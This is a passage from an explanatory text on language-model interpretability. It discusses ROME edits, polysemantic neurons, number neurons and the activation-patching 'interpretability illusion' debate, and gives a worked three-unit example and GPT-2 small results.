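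Even a successful edit may not change the fact as a person would understand it. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed *The capital of Canada is* with *Rome*, but when a sentence began with *Ottawa*, it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. These failures show that the edit changed something narrower than the fact, though the model may still have had the fact originally, since it could store the two directions or the two wordings separately.

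Hase and colleagues say that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always show how to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues think it will, but only if researchers study attention and whole circuits, not just MLP blocks.

### Whether the neuron stands for a concept

Polysemantic neurons are the main problem for this claim. Suppose a neuron is active on words for women, on French text and on closing brackets in code. Its activation is 2 at *nurse* and 0 at *man*, and it raises the logit of *she*. Its AIE on the gender prompts can be large and reproducible even if gender accounts for only a small part of the text that activates it.

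The neuron's output vector is also the same each time, so it pushes towards *she* after a closing bracket as well, unless later layers counteract the push or are unaffected by it there. The AIE doesn't measure the neuron's other uses, because the prompts contain no French or code.

Reading the texts that activate a neuron most strongly helps, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that examples from different datasets can suggest conflicting meanings for the same neuron. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions written by a language model and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. A better check covers the neuron's whole range of activations, on text unrelated to the behaviour.

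Even a neuron that responds to only one thing may be responding to something simpler than its label suggests. Wu, Zhao and Chen found neurons whose activation tracks the number in a sentence such as *The number is 17*. Such a neuron might represent size, or it might just recognise certain digits. To help distinguish these possibilities, they repeated the test with numbers written as words, such as *seventeen*. In models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, they looked at neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of a range. These neurons' responses to digits and to words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. They seem to track size to some extent, although part of their response depends on how the number is written.

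How the researchers chose neurons also affected what the neurons appeared to represent. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only those whose activation rises or falls steadily as the number grows. When they allowed for a curve, they also found neurons that respond most to a particular range. A study that used only linear correlation could have concluded that these range-specific neurons don't exist.

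Patching one neuron at a time would also miss a concept that is a pattern over many neurons. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that researchers have known since the 1980s that concepts can take this form and that single neurons often play several roles. They prefer to patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. They find the direction by training it to change the model's output in the desired way.

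### The patching illusion

Patching a direction has a problem of its own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They explain it with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5. Patching each unit alone gives these effects:

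| Unit | Original value | Counterfactual value | Weight in the output | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 |

Unit $h_1$ tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but never changes. Only $h_3$ transmits the input's effect to the output, so only $h_3$ has a nonzero indirect effect.

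To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter changes the activations only by their difference along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\big]\,v.$$

If $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, the patched activations are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ gives the same output, although $v$ doesn't include $h_3$. The difference in $h_1$ determines the size of the patch, but the patch also changes $h_2$, to a value that no input ever gives it.

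In GPT-2 small, the down-projection of an MLP block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP block to change which of two names the model predicts in the task with the repeated name. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Most of the effect therefore depended on a part of the direction that cannot change the output by itself.

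The same mechanism may explain why edits work in unexpected layers. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. An edit can therefore activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even if the edited layer didn't store the fact.

#### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good explanation can include such directions too. They show that the test would also class $h_3$ as an illusion, even though that unit does pass on the input. When they keep only the part of its axis that affects the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

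The calculation is flawed because it doesn't rescale the remaining part to length 1, which the patching formula requires. With that correction, $h_3$ keeps its whole effect, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because this small network's output depends on only one direction. Without the correction, $h_3$ keeps 20% of its effect and the illusory direction keeps 40%. The test fails to separate them either way, so the example still supports the reply's wider point that the test can't be trusted everywhere.

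In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the trained direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logits still matters, because several components usually share a signal and three such shifts together would change the answer.

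#### How far it applies to single neurons

The illusion in its original form can't occur when the experimenter patches one MLP neuron, because it requires a direction that combines a neuron whose activation changes with the prompt and another that affects the output. A neuron like $h_1$ has an indirect effect of zero because no later component uses its activation, and so does a neuron like $h_2$ because its activation is the same on both prompts. A single neuron with a high score must both change with the prompt and affect the output.

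A related problem does apply. Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as a patch separating two parts of a component whose effects normally cancel. Patching one of the two cancelling neurons in the earlier pronoun example does this. Each neuron has an activation that it takes in normal runs, but the combination never occurs in one, because the other neuron would have changed too. If a neuron has a large effect while its whole MLP block has almost none, this kind of cancellation is a likely reason.

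The distinction is also less clear for hidden-state coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes in their linear network can give the illusory direction the role of $h_3$. The residual stream also allows such rotations, so there is no more reason to treat a coordinate as the unit that really carries the information than to treat many other directions that way.

### What a low score shows

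A low AIE is evidence that the neuron carried little of the difference between the prompts at the patched position, if the patch was exact and the effects on individual prompts are also small.

A low score doesn't show that the neuron is unnecessary for the behaviour. The neuron may have the same activation on both prompts, or another component may compensate when the neuron's activation changes. Ablating the neuron addresses the first problem, and ablating groups of neurons helps with the second.

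A neuron with a low score may still be able to produce the behaviour. Unit $h_2$ in the small network scores zero, but setting it to 2 raises the output by 4. Some neurons that are useful for steering a model may therefore rank low. To find them, an experimenter has to try activations that neither prompt produces, then check whether the model still writes normally.

A neuron with a low score on one behaviour may be essential to another. For example, a neuron's score on gender prompts doesn't show whether it matters for arithmetic. Finding a neuron that affects arithmetic but not pronouns requires measuring its effect on both. A low score on pronouns is useful evidence of specificity only if the neuron also has a high score on arithmetic.

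A low score is especially hard to interpret as evidence about what a neuron stores when both prompts draw on the knowledge in question. If both prompts ask for a capital city, a neuron that stores the general fact that countries have capitals may have the same activation on each and score zero. If only one prompt asked for a capital, the neuron's activation could differ between them and its score could be nonzero.

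A neuron with a low score can still encode the concept. Unit $h_1$ follows the input perfectly, so a probe could read the input from it without error, but its value doesn't affect the output.
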